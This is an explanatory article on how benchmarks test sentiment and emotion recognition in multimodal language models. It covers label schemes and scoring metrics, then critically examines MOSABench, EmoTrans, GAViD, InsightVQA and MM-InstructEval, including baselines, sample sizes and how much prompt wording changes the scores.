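# Benchmarks of sentiment and emotion understanding in multimodal language models

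## What an emotion benchmark asks a model to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with answers that its makers treat as correct, plus a rule for scoring a system's replies. Benchmarks of sentiment and emotion understanding test multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which accept images, video or audio as well as text. A typical item pairs a photograph, or a clip a few seconds long, with a question about how somebody in it seems to feel. The reply earns a point if it matches a label that human annotators chose.

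The tests belong to affective computing, the study of machines that recognise or express emotion. For most of the field's history, researchers trained a small network for one dataset and one list of outputs. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the move away from that practice. With an MLLM, the researcher writes the task as an ordinary instruction and the model answers in words. In zero-shot testing, the model gets the instruction but no worked examples or training on the task.

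### What the model receives

A modality is a kind of input signal, which can be text, audio or visual. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A separate encoder turns each signal into lists of numbers, and a connector converts those into the format the language model uses for words. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the clip, the instruction and what it has already written. Text can serve both as the instruction, which tells the model what to do, and as a transcript of the speech, which is evidence about the clip.

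Models usually receive video as still frames that software picks from it. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second, which yields few frames from emotion clips because they are short. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) cuts scenes from the sitcom *Friends* into single utterances that average 3.59 seconds, or about four frames. *DFEW* (Jiang, Zong and colleagues, 2020) collects clips of facial expressions from films, and about a third of those with a single clear label last two seconds or less. A grimace that falls between two frames never reaches the model. Newer Gemini models have a mode in which the model requests segments and adjusts the frame rate, but Google recommends it mainly for long videos.

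A model tested on a video benchmark may receive pictures and text but no sound. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on emotional video clips and listed the inputs each one received. Seven received frames, sound and text, and two received sound and text without pictures. The other eleven received no audio, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and all three Gemini models, although Gemini models do accept sound. A transcript gives these models the words but not the tone of voice, which carries most of the message in sarcasm.

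### Sentiment, emotion, and whose emotion

Sentiment is a positive, neutral or negative attitude, sometimes rated for strength. Emotion is more specific and covers named states such as anger or relief. A fixed rule can assign a sentiment to many emotions. Poria and colleagues counted anger, disgust, fear and sadness as negative and joy as positive, but their annotators had to sort every surprised utterance by hand, since a surprised person may be delighted or appalled.

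A model's score depends heavily on how finely the benchmark divides its labels. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *CH-SIMS*, trained a small network to rate sentiment in Chinese video clips and scored the same output at several levels of detail. Its accuracy was 82% with two classes, 69% with three and 38% with five. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how many classes there were.

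A question about emotion must also specify whose emotion it concerns. Expressed emotion is what a person in the picture or clip appears to convey, while evoked emotion is what the picture or clip makes its viewer feel. A photograph of a grinning dictator expresses joy but evokes a different emotion in most viewers. Annotators easily confuse the two, which is why Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (2016), in *MOSI*, told raters of their opinion videos to judge the speaker's sentiment regardless of whether they agreed with the speaker. If a picture shows several people, the question must also name a target, the person or thing whose sentiment it concerns.

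An observer's label does not record what the person actually feels. Wu and colleagues treat experienced emotion as a separate task, in which researchers measure bodily signals such as brain activity and often use participants' own reports as the labels. People can also disagree with observers about what their own expressions convey. In *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) asked six actors to label their own improvised scenes, and the actors matched the observers' majority label 60% of the time. Individual observers matched it 79% of the time, though their own votes had helped to determine it. Researchers also dispute whether a face is good evidence of a feeling at all.

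### Two ways of writing an emotion down

The more common method is to use a list of named categories. Many datasets start from the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman made standard (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and add neutral. Others use a list that psychologists derived from people's responses to images, which includes more pleasant states, such as awe, amusement and contentment.

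The alternative is to rate each moment on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from a sense of submission to one of control. Arousal distinguishes excitement from relaxation, which are both pleasant, and dominance distinguishes anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and agitated. Busso and colleagues used both methods on the same recordings. For the scales, annotators picked the figure that fitted from rows of five cartoon figures, so they didn't have to interpret words like "frustrated".

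A category does not record intensity, so mild irritation and fury can both be labeled "anger". A point on three scales records intensity but does not name the emotion, and most users want a name. Busso and colleagues noted that a long list of categories lowers agreement between annotators, while a short one describes the emotion poorly. Benchmarks for MLLMs mostly use categories or graded sentiment.

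### One question from clip to score

In an invented example, a man in a four-second clip opens a parcel, finds a broken mug and mutters "Great, just what I needed" in a flat voice, frowning. When the dataset was made, two of three annotators labelled the clip negative and one labelled it neutral. The majority vote makes negative the reference label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

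The test program samples four frames, adds the audio if the model accepts it, and perhaps adds a transcript. It then tells the model to decide whether the speaker expresses positive, neutral or negative sentiment. Real prompts are similar. One in *MER-R1* (2026), a paper on emotion reasoning, asks the model to convert a set of emotion words into a sentiment and includes the line "Please choose the most likely sentiment from the candidates". A fixed list of candidates is called a closed label set. Zhang and colleagues put every candidate label into their prompts because they judged that MLLMs could not yet handle the open-ended version. In an open-vocabulary test, the model gets no list and names the emotion in its own words, which makes scoring much harder.

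Suppose the model replies that the word "great" sounds positive, but that the frown points to annoyance, so the answer is negative. A person can see that this is correct, but a program has to extract the answer, and its extraction rule can change the score. A program that takes the first label word records "positive" and marks the item wrong, while one that takes the last records "negative" and marks it right. A program that accepts only one-word replies may reject the answer, and the researchers must then decide whether to count it as an error or exclude it from the total.

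Some teams use a judge model for this step, which is a language model that grades other models' replies. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to split each reply into steps, with the prediction last, and GPT-4o to compare that prediction with the reference label. A judge model can handle untidy wording, but the score then depends on a product that its maker can withdraw. GPT-4o was no longer available to the *MER-R1* team, so they graded every method in their comparison with a Gemini model instead. Their scores can be compared fairly with each other, but not exactly with scores that GPT-4o produced.

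### Accuracy, F1 and the baselines

Accuracy is the share of items on which the extracted answer equals the reference label. It is easy to interpret, but a model can inflate it by always choosing the most common label. For example, if a test set has 50 neutral, 30 negative and 20 positive clips, a model that always answers "neutral" is 50% accurate.

If half the clips in a three-label benchmark are labeled "neutral", a program that always answers "neutral" gets 50% accuracy. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common label. The uniform-guess baseline is the expected accuracy from picking a label at random with equal chances, which is one divided by the number of labels, or 33% here. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a random baseline of this type in its comparison of models. When one label is much more common than the others, the majority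 baseline is harder to beat, and a model can score well above the uniform-guess baseline but still below the majority baseline.

F1 exposes the trick by scoring each label separately. Precision for "neutral" is the share of "neutral" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of truly neutral clips that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

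The program that always answers "neutral" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 there is 0.67. It never answers "negative" or "positive", so by convention each of those labels gets an F1 of zero. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three scores, (0.67 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.22. Weighted F1 weights each label's F1 by its share of the clips, which gives 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33.

By comparison, a model that uses the clips gets 20 of the 50 neutral clips right, 18 of the 30 negative ones and 12 of the 20 positive ones. Across the whole set, it answers "neutral" 35 times, "negative" 38 times and "positive" 27 times.

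| System | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 50% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Uniform guess (expected) | 33% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Model that uses the clips | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the first system from the third, but their macro F1 scores differ widely. Random guessing even has a higher macro F1 than the constant answer. Jiang and colleagues address the same problem by reporting unweighted average recall alongside accuracy. This measure averages the recall for each label with equal weight, so always answering "neutral" scores 0.33, the same as random guessing.

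Macro F1 counts rare labels as much as common ones, so a few lucky answers on a rare label can change the score. In the MELD test set, only 50 of the 2,610 utterances are labeled fear. The F1 for fear depends mostly on those 50 utterances, but it has a one-seventh weight in the macro F1.

Real datasets are often as lopsided as the invented one. MELD, DFEW and CAER, a collection of television clips introduced in *Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019), all use seven categories, so uniform guessing gets 14% on each. "Neutral" is the most common label in all three, but always choosing it would score 48% on MELD's test set, about 35% on CAER as a whole and 22% on the single-label part of DFEW. An accuracy of 40% is therefore well above the majority baseline on DFEW but below it on MELD.

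### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who both label most clips neutral will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond the rate that chance would produce, given how often each uses each label. Fleiss' kappa does the same for a larger group of raters, using the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. Both have the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

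so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula works on the invented test set too, if the reference labels stand in for a second rater. The program that always answers "neutral" agrees with them on 50% of clips, chance predicts 50%, and kappa is 0. The model that uses the clips gets 0.24.

Researchers use kappa mainly to measure agreement between human annotators, and sometimes to check a judge model against people. Zhang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between their judge and human experts. Poria and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 for the seven emotions in MELD and 0.91 for the three sentiments, which are "moderate" and "almost perfect" on the scale that Jiang and colleagues print. Part of that gap probably comes from the labelling procedure, since a fixed rule converted six of the seven emotions into sentiments and annotators made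 a new judgement only for surprise.

### Datasets that recur

Much of the material in MLLM benchmarks comes from older collections, which researchers built for specialised systems. Seven of them come up repeatedly.

- **IEMOCAP** (2008): about twelve hours of ten actors in scripted and improvised two-person scenes, with both emotion categories and ratings of valence, arousal and dominance.
- **CMU-MOSI** (2016): 2,199 opinion segments from 93 YouTube videos, each with the average of five sentiment ratings from −3 to +3.
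- **MELD** (2018): about 13,000 utterances from *Friends*, with seven emotion labels and three sentiment labels.
- **CAER** (2019): 13,201 clips from 79 television shows in seven categories, which Lee and colleagues collected to study how the scene around a face helps to identify the emotion.
- **DFEW** (2020): 16,372 film clips with ten annotations each in seven categories; 12,059 of them have a single label, on which at least seven annotators agreed.
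- **CH-SIMS** (2020): 2,281 Chinese clips from films, television series and variety shows, with separate sentiment labels for the text, the audio, the silent video and the whole.
- **MAFW** (2022): 10,045 clips that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MAFW*, sorted into eleven single emotions and 32 combinations, with 1,097 of the clips taken from DFEW.

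## MOSABench: the sentiment of two people in one picture

Most older datasets attach each label to one speaker or one face, but photographs on social media often show two people whose feelings differ, such as the winner and the loser of a match. *MOSABench* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such pictures. Each item is a post with a picture and the names of two targets, and the model must give a separate sentiment for each.

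### Why a second person makes the task harder

Pictures of two people are harder partly because the model must judge both correctly. If it judges each person correctly 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get both right only 49% of the time, even though it is no worse at judging either one.

Another part is binding, the ability to keep track of which features belong to which object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) gives the example of telling a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. A model doesn't need binding when the picture shows only one person, because any smile must be that person's. With two people, it can correctly detect a smile and a scowl but assign them to the wrong faces. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), vision-language models get noticeably worse when a scene is cluttered or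 its objects share features, and two human faces share nearly all of their features.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, measured this kind of mistake with colours. They collected 524 images with groups of three to six things of the same kind, more than a third of them groups of people. They asked models questions such as what colour the leftmost car is, and counted how often a model gave a wrong answer that was true of another member of the group. This happened on 34% of questions for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on 9.3% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and on 5.8% for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

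About 80% of these swaps came from an immediate neighbour, but a model that copied from another member at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time, because most groups had only three members. Colour is much easier to read than emotion, so the swap rates may not carry over to faces. When Xu and colleagues cropped the picture to the target, LLaVA-1.5 gained 20 points of accuracy, while Gemini-3.5-Flash stayed level and Qwen3-VL-Plus lost two points. Neighbours seem to explain many of the weak model's errors but few of the strong models' errors.

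MOSABench adds a step because it identifies its targets by name. A model must first work out which face belongs to the named person, perhaps from the text of the post, a shirt number or its memory of a public figure. Some companies train their models not to recognise real people by their faces, which makes this harder.

### Posts, targets and distances

The posts come from three older collections of Twitter data. Twitter15 and Twitter17 are standard sets for targeted sentiment analysis, the task of judging the attitude towards a particular name. TwiBot-20 is for detecting automated accounts and has no sentiment labels, so its posts needed new ones. Song and colleagues report 1,047 images in total, and each target has a positive, neutral or negative reference label.

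Each image also has a distance label, which a program computes in four steps:

1. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in the picture and gives each box a category and a confidence.
2. The program keeps the boxes in the category "person" and selects the two with the highest confidence.
3. If those two boxes overlap, the picture goes into the overlapping group.
4. If they do not, the program compares the distance between them with a threshold that depends on a constant, k. Pictures below the threshold are "close" and the rest are "far".

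Song and colleagues never give the value of k, so another team cannot reproduce the line between close and far.

The tested models reply in their own words, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns each reply into one label per target. This is cheaper than a large judge model, but the small model's mistakes count against the model under test. If a reply describes somebody as "composed", for example, Qwen2.5-7B has to choose between neutral and positive.

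A model earns 3 points for an image if it gets both people's sentiment labels right, 1 point if it gets one right and 0 if it gets both wrong. Song and colleagues report the average over all images, along with F1.

### Results from 2024

Alibaba's open model mPLUG-Owl had the highest overall F1 among the leading models, at 73.2. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot reached 68.6, Google's Gemini 57.3 and GPT-4o 48.1. Most models scored lower on pictures in the far group.

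The ranking is odd because GPT-4o was among the strongest general models of its time. One possible reason is that Twitter15 and Twitter17 had been public for years, labels included, so some models may have trained on them. Another is that a model that declines to discuss a named person loses the points for that target, even if it reads faces well. Either way, the ranking dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models. The test is also harder to repeat than it should be, because only subscribers can open the files in Song's data listing for *MOSABench* (2024) on IEEE DataPort.

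### What a constant answer would score

The 3/1/0 rule makes scores hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a model is right about any one person with probability p, and its errors on the two people are independent. It gets both right with probability p² and exactly one right with probability 2p(1 − p), so its expected score is

3p² + 2p(1 − p) = p² + 2p

Neutral labels make up 49.4% of the benchmark. A program that always answers "neutral" therefore has p = 0.494 and an expected score of about 1.23, compared with GPT-4o's 1.28.

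In the published breakdown, GPT-4o got both people right on 34.05% of images, one right on 26.05% and neither on 39.90%. Its accuracy per person was therefore 34.05% plus half of 26.05%, or 47.1%, slightly below the majority baseline. It scored above 1.23 only because it tended to get both people in an image right or both wrong. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten both right on 22% of images rather than 34%. It may often have given both people the same label, or produced replies that failed entirely and so counted as wrong for both.

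Without the independence assumption, the expected score of a constant answer is 2p plus the share of images on which both answers are right. Two people in the same picture often share a mood, and a constant answer scores higher the more often their labels match.

| System | Right per person | Both right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.78 |
| Always "neutral", labels independent | 49.4% | 24.4% | 1.23 |
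| Always "neutral", labels always match | 49.4% | 49.4% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 34.1% | 1.28 |

Always answering "neutral" for both people would be more accurate than GPT-4o if both were neutral in more than about 29% of the pictures, which is quite possible. GPT-4o compares better on F1, where Song and colleagues report 48.1 out of 100 and a constant answer would get at most about 33. If the 48.1 is a macro or weighted average, GPT-4o was clearly responding to the posts, though it may still be less accurate than the constant answer.

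### How many images stand behind the scores

The published percentages fit a total of 837 images, not 1,047. GPT-4o's 34.05%, for example, matches 285 out of 837, but no whole number of images out of 1,047 gives that percentage. The other two figures match 218 and 334 images, which bring the total to 837. The three distance groups, with 261, 478 and 98 images, also add up to 837. The results seem to leave out 210 images, perhaps because the detector did not find two people in them.

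Even on the full set, GPT-4o's average of 1.28 has a 95% interval of about ±0.09, so 1.23 lies well inside it. The "far" group has only 98 images, so a share near 50% there has an interval of about ±10 points, compared with ±4.5 points in the group of 478. A single model's results would have to differ by about 11 points between those groups before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Most models did worse on the far group, but they all saw the same 98 pictures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those pictures are harder for some other reason, such as a smaller share of neutral labels, every model will score lower. People who stand far apart also tend to appear in wide shots, where each face covers few pixels. That would lower scores even if the models had no trouble telling the two people apart. If anything, the binding account would predict the reverse, with most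 confusion where people overlap.

The distance label has a more basic fault. The program measures the distance between the two people detected with the highest confidence, who may not be the two people named in the post. In a photograph of a team celebrating, the most confident boxes may belong to two players in the foreground, while the post is about the goalkeeper and the coach. The distance label then has nothing to do with the question. Matching each name to a box by hand would have fixed this, and is manageable for about a thousand pictures.

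### The face or the post

In one example from Song and colleagues' paper, the two targets are the Midwest and the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Neither is a person, so the sentiment can only come from the text, and the distance between two detected people is meaningless for such an item.

The example raises a wider doubt about the labels. In targeted sentiment analysis, the label usually records the attitude a post expresses towards a named person, not the emotion that person shows or the one the picture evokes. If somebody posts a photograph of a tennis player in tears with the words "So proud of her, what a fight", the face is sad but the author's attitude is positive. A mocking post about a beaming politician is the opposite case. If the reference labels follow the author's attitude, a model that reads both faces correctly and answers accordingly gets both items wrong.

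MOSABench's scores therefore mix at least two abilities, and a model could do well on many items by reading the text and ignoring the picture. Running the same models on the text alone would show how much the pictures contribute. Blurring the faces while leaving the rest of the scene intact would be a useful second check.

### Emotion per person in video

*EmoTrans* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 1,000 short video clips in which people's emotions may change, avoids some of these problems. About 71% of the clips show one person, 24% show two and 5% show three to five. The annotators identified each person by clothing, position or another visible feature, so the model does not need to know anyone's name. They labelled what they could see and hear in the clip rather than an author's attitude.

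In one task, the model must say whether each person's emotion changes. In another, it must choose each person's emotions before and after the change from a list of seven. When a clip showed several people, average accuracy across the models fell from 77.0% to 46.0% on detecting a change and from 41.2% to 15.8% on naming the emotions.

Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of matching emotional cues to the right person. They do not state whether an answer counts as correct only if the model is right about every person in the clip, but the benchmark has exactly one detection question per clip, which suggests that it does. If so, scores would drop simply because the model has to be right about more people. The middle column below gives the accuracy that this effect alone would produce, assuming independent errors, the overall mix of group sizes and three people in each of the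 larger groups.

| Model and task | One person | Several people, computed | Several people, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, detecting a change | 80.6% | 63% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detecting a change | 82.0% | 65% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, detecting a change | 78.7% | 60% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4, naming the emotions | 48.3% | 21% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, naming the emotions | 43.4% | 17% | 19.8% |
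| Qwen3.5-122B, naming the emotions | 46.4% | 20% | 20.7% |

The arithmetic accounts for the whole drop in naming emotions. If the strict rule applies, these models name each person's emotions about as well in a group as they do for somebody alone. The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the drop in detecting changes, especially for Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 17 points below the computed figure. Base rates may be part of the reason. Somebody's emotion changes in 724 of the 1,000 clips, so "yes" is usually the right answer for a lone person. In a group, one person's emotion may change while another's stays the same, and a model that habitually answers "yes" will be wrong about the second person.

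### One label for a whole group

Other researchers avoid the question of who feels what by giving one label to the whole group, a task called group affect recognition. For *GAViD*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) cut 321 YouTube videos into 5,091 clips of about five seconds, each with at least two people. Three annotators labelled each clip positive, neutral or negative, with a fourth to settle three-way splits, and the team discarded clips that still had no majority. Kumar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72, which is good agreement, though including the discarded clips would probably have lowered it.

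In one group-affect example, a boss scolds an employee in an office, and the group label is negative. The boss is presumably angry and the employee frightened or ashamed, but one label covers both. A model can get that label right without working out who feels what, so in this respect group affect is easier to predict than the sentiment of each person, which MOSABench tests.

General video models still did poorly on it. Video-GPT got 51.9% of the test clips right and LLaVA-NeXT 54.8%, while 51% of the clips in the whole dataset are positive. LLaVA-NeXT's F1 was only 0.39, which suggests that it often gave the most common answer. CAGNet, a network that Kumar and colleagues trained on their own data, reached 63.2% with an F1 of 0.61.

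CAGNet had the advantage of a written description of each scene in its input. A multimodal model generated these descriptions, and the annotators checked them while labelling the emotions. The descriptions may have influenced the annotators' judgements. If so, they gave CAGNet a hint about the labels that the general models did not get.

A newer general model does much better on still pictures. *LG-GER* (Khan, Li and Tong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash zero-shot on two sets of group photographs with the same three labels. The model scored 84.7% on GroupEmoW and 75.0% on GAF 3.0. It was nearly perfect on positive groups but got only 64.0% of the neutral ones right on GroupEmoW and 41.6% on GAF 3.0. This bias away from neutral is the opposite of what would help on MOSABench, where neutral is the most common label.

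Khan and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on each dataset, using Gemini's notes about regions of the training images as extra guidance. It reached 92.4% on GroupEmoW and 84.1% on GAF 3.0. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, the scores fell to 88.2% on GroupEmoW and 79.5% on GAF 3.0. So about half of its lead over Gemini came from learning patterns specific to one dataset, such as where the annotators drew the line between neutral and positive. A zero-shot model can't learn these patterns, which explains part of its shortfall on any such benchmark.

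With individual and group labels on the same videos, one could test directly whether a model that recognizes a group's emotion also recognizes its members' emotions. *Gems* (2025) provides both, along with labels for the emotion of the situation. Its zero-shot test of a general video model is of little use as a measurement, because the model scored barely above zero on group emotion. That is far below chance, which suggests unusable replies more than misread emotions.

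### Emotion of the whole image

*InsightVQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists MOSABench among earlier benchmarks. Its own questions ask about the emotion of the image as a whole, then about the visual evidence for that emotion and a suitable response. The dataset is far larger than MOSABench, with 138,008 images and 725,000 question-answer pairs, but no question asks how one person's sentiment differs from another's.

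Labelling the emotions automatically made this scale possible. Wang and colleagues used a model they had tuned on an emotion dataset to sort the images into clusters, and assigned each cluster to one of eight emotions or to neutral. They dropped the neutral cluster and kept each remaining image only if at least one of two specialised emotion classifiers agreed with its cluster's label. Experts checked a sample of 6,400 images and accepted 92.5% of the labels.

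Wang and colleagues first tried general MLLMs as annotators but abandoned them. Two of the models, from the Qwen and InternVL families, labelled more than half of the images "contentment".

On the benchmark's perception questions, which cover the emotion and whether it is pleasant, the general models scored between 50.6% and 58.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 56.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56.4% and GPT-4o 50.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 72-billion-parameter version by four points. InsightNet, a model that Wang and colleagues tuned on their own training images, reached 76.3%. Its training labels came from the same pipeline as the test labels, so the gap partly measures how well it learned to imitate the two classifiers and the clustering program that produced them.

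DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.2%, slightly more than GPT-4o, although its public release accepts only text. If it answered without seeing the pictures, the questions and answer options alone reveal a good deal about the correct answers, and the general models' scores are weaker evidence of visual understanding than they appear to be.

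## MM-InstructEval: how far the form of the question changes the answer

A zero-shot score depends on the prompt as well as the model. The model is given no examples, so the instruction alone has to convey what the labels mean and what form the reply should take. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce different scores from the same model on the same pictures. A team that tries only one prompt can't tell whether a weak result comes from how well the model reads emotion or from how it handles the wording of the prompt.

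Sometimes a model fails to follow the prompt at all. *Donate or Create?* (2025), which compares ways to collect emotional social media posts, includes a zero-shot test of six small open models. The researchers accepted a reply only if, after light cleaning, it was exactly one of the six emotion words offered. They dropped two models that gave almost no valid replies. They prompted the other four up to 30 times per post until they had five valid replies, so a model that followed the format only one time in six was not penalized.

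*MM-InstructEval* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of wording directly by giving ten versions of each instruction to 45 models, 36 that accept images and 9 that accept only text.

### The data and the ten instructions

The benchmark draws on 16 existing datasets, ten of which concern sentiment or emotion. In seven of the ten, the model judges a whole post or clip. MVSA-Single and MVSA-Multiple contain social media posts with three sentiment labels, and TumEmo sorts posts into seven emotions. MOSI and the larger MOSEI contain opinion videos, and each appears in a two-label and a seven-label version.

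Most MLLMs of the time accepted only one image, so Yang and colleagues gave them the transcript and one randomly chosen frame from each video. Voting over three frames gave similar results. The frame seems to have added little, since ChatGPT scored 89.6% on two-label MOSI without images, and the best multimodal model on the full set scored 90.5%.

The questions in the other three datasets are about a named target. These datasets are Twitter-2015 and Twitter-2017, which supplied posts to MOSABench, and MASAD, which has only positive and negative labels. According to *An Empirical Study on Configuring In-Context Learning Demonstrations* (2025), the Twitter sets began as tests of finding names in text, and other researchers added the sentiment labels later.

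Every instruction contains the task's name, a definition that lists the labels, the required output format, the post and the question. The ten versions differ mainly in layout. Instruction 2 uses the plain words "Question" and "Answer", while instructions 5 and 7 add a list of options. Others mark one line as the human's and the next as the AI's, a layout that some models were trained on.

### Four ways to score a model and its prompts

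Yang and colleagues start from acc(m, d, i), the accuracy of model m on dataset d with instruction i. Best performance is the highest accuracy over the ten instructions:

best(m, d) = maximum over i of acc(m, d, i)

Mean relative gain compares the model with the average of all models on the same instruction, then averages the result over instructions:

gain(m, d) = average over i of 100 × [acc(m, d, i) − mean(d, i)] / mean(d, i)

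Here mean(d, i) is the average accuracy of all models on that dataset with that instruction. Swapping the roles of models and instructions gives the average gain of an instruction. Stability is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across instructions, so a lower number means a steadier model:

stability(m, d) = √( average over i of [acc(m, d, i) − mean(m, d)]² )

In this formula, mean(m, d) is the model's average over instructions. An invented table with two models and three instructions shows how the measures can disagree:

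| | Instr. 1 | Instr. 2 | Instr. 3 | Best | Gain | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% | −0.6% | 8.2 |
| Model B | 52% | 50% | 48% | 52% | +0.6% | 1.6 |
| Mean of models | 56% | 50% | 44% | | | |

Model A's gain is the average of 4/56, 0 and −4/44, which is −0.6%. Both models average 50% accuracy, but A's best performance is eight points higher because its accuracy varies more.

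Best performance is also biased upward, because it uses the test labels to choose the instruction. If all ten instructions were equally good for a model and their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors on average. That is about 2.4 points on the 1,037 items of Twitter-2015, and about 7.5 points on a subset of 100. The real bias is smaller, because the model answers the same items under all ten instructions and repeats many of its errors.

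The last measure, adaptability, is the fit between a model and an instruction:

fit(m, i) = (number of datasets on which i is among m's top K instructions) / (K × number of datasets)

Yang and colleagues set K to 3. An instruction that ranks in a model's top three on 12 of the 16 datasets scores 12/(16 × 3), or 0.25. The maximum is 0.33, and an instruction ranked at random would score about 0.10.

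### Sentiment towards a named target

The table below gives the best performance of some of the models. The majority baseline uses label counts from *Target-oriented Sentiment Classification with Sequential Cross-modal Semantic Graph* (2022), which lists 607 of the 1,037 test items in Twitter-2015 and 573 of the 1,234 in Twitter-2017 as neutral. The last row is WisDoM, a system trained on this task that has the highest scores in a comparison table in *Explainable Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Dependency-guided Large Language Model* (2026).

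| System | Twitter-2015 | Twitter-2017 | MASAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 58.5% | 46.4% | n/a |
| Flan-T5-XXL (text only) | 72.1% | 63.7% | 74.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 70.8% | 64.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 61.3% | 81.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 54.5% | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4V (subset) | 53.9% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o (subset) | 51.9% | 57.7% | 81.4% |
| WisDoM (trained) | 81.5% | 77.6% | n/a |

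On Twitter-2015, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro Vision all scored below the majority baseline, even with each model's best instruction. They did much better than the baseline on Twitter-2017, so they could do the task. They may have found sentiment in posts that the annotators considered neutral, which would lower their scores most on Twitter-2015, the dataset with the most neutral labels.

The figures for GPT-4V and GPT-4o are also imprecise, because Yang and colleagues tested the expensive models on about a tenth of each dataset. The published percentages for Twitter-2015 are consistent with a sample of 104 items, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. For MVSA-Single, they are consistent with only 42 items, of which Claude 3 Opus got 34 right, the top score and two more than GPT-4V.

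Some models apparently got their best scores by ignoring the question. The text-only LLaMA-1-7B did best with Instruction 3, scoring 58.53% on Twitter-2015 and 46.43% on Twitter-2017, which are exactly the shares of neutral labels. It almost certainly answered "neutral" every time, and the best-performance measure selected the instruction that led it to do so. LLaMA-2-7B and Multimodal-GPT also scored exactly 58.53% on Twitter-2015.

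The table also suggests that the pictures matter little on the Twitter sets. BLIP-2 adds a vision component to Flan-T5-XXL, but it scored about a point lower than Flan-T5-XXL alone on Twitter-2015 and a point higher on Twitter-2017. On MASAD it scored three points higher. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (2025) reports the opposite test, with ResNet-Target, a trained model that relies on the image. It reached 59.5% on Twitter-2015, one point above the majority baseline, and 57.9% on Twitter-2017, 11 points above the baseline. So the images carry some information about the target's sentiment, but much less than the text does.

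### How far the scores moved with wording

BLIP-2's accuracy on Twitter-2015 had a standard deviation of 9.0 points across the ten instructions. Two instructions picked at random would typically give scores about 13 points apart, which is more than the gap between most of the models in the table. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on two-label MOSI and 0.5 on MASAD. Flan-T5-XXL shows the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points on Twitter-2015 and less than one on the other two.

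The neutral label probably explains much of this. MASAD and two-label MOSI offer only positive and negative, and these models chose between them in much the same way whatever the wording. With a neutral option, the model also has to decide how much feeling counts as sentiment, and a small change in wording can shift that threshold. Other models were sensitive to wording even with two labels. LLaMA-Adapter V2 reached 86.4% on two-label MOSI at best, but its standard deviation across instructions was 23.6 points, which suggests that some instructions made its replies unusable.

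On Twitter-2015, the average relative gain of an instruction across the multimodal models ranged from −20% for instruction 8 to +12% for instruction 5. If the average accuracy were 45%, instruction 8 would give 36% and instruction 5 about 50%.

No single instruction suited every model. Instruction 2, the plain question-and-answer layout, worked well for most of them, and instruction 10 did badly on average. But the models built on Flan-T5 did well with instructions 9 and 10. The closed commercial models did worst with instructions 6 and 9, which use markers to label lines as the human's or the AI's. Testing every model with the same prompt therefore gives some an advantage, even if that prompt works best on average.

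The published figures for the newer models are inconsistent, however. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4V-9B have almost the same gain on Twitter-2015, about 64% and 65%, and both have standard deviations below half a point. Their best accuracies should therefore be almost equal too, but they are 64.4% and 52.4%. At least one of the three measures must come from different runs or contain an error, so the low standard deviations are weak evidence that these models are steady.

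The rankings are out of date, since the last tests were run in February 2025 and stronger models have replaced those at the top. Yang and colleagues also warn that some models had been trained on one of the benchmark's science datasets, and say that the closed models' training data could not be checked.

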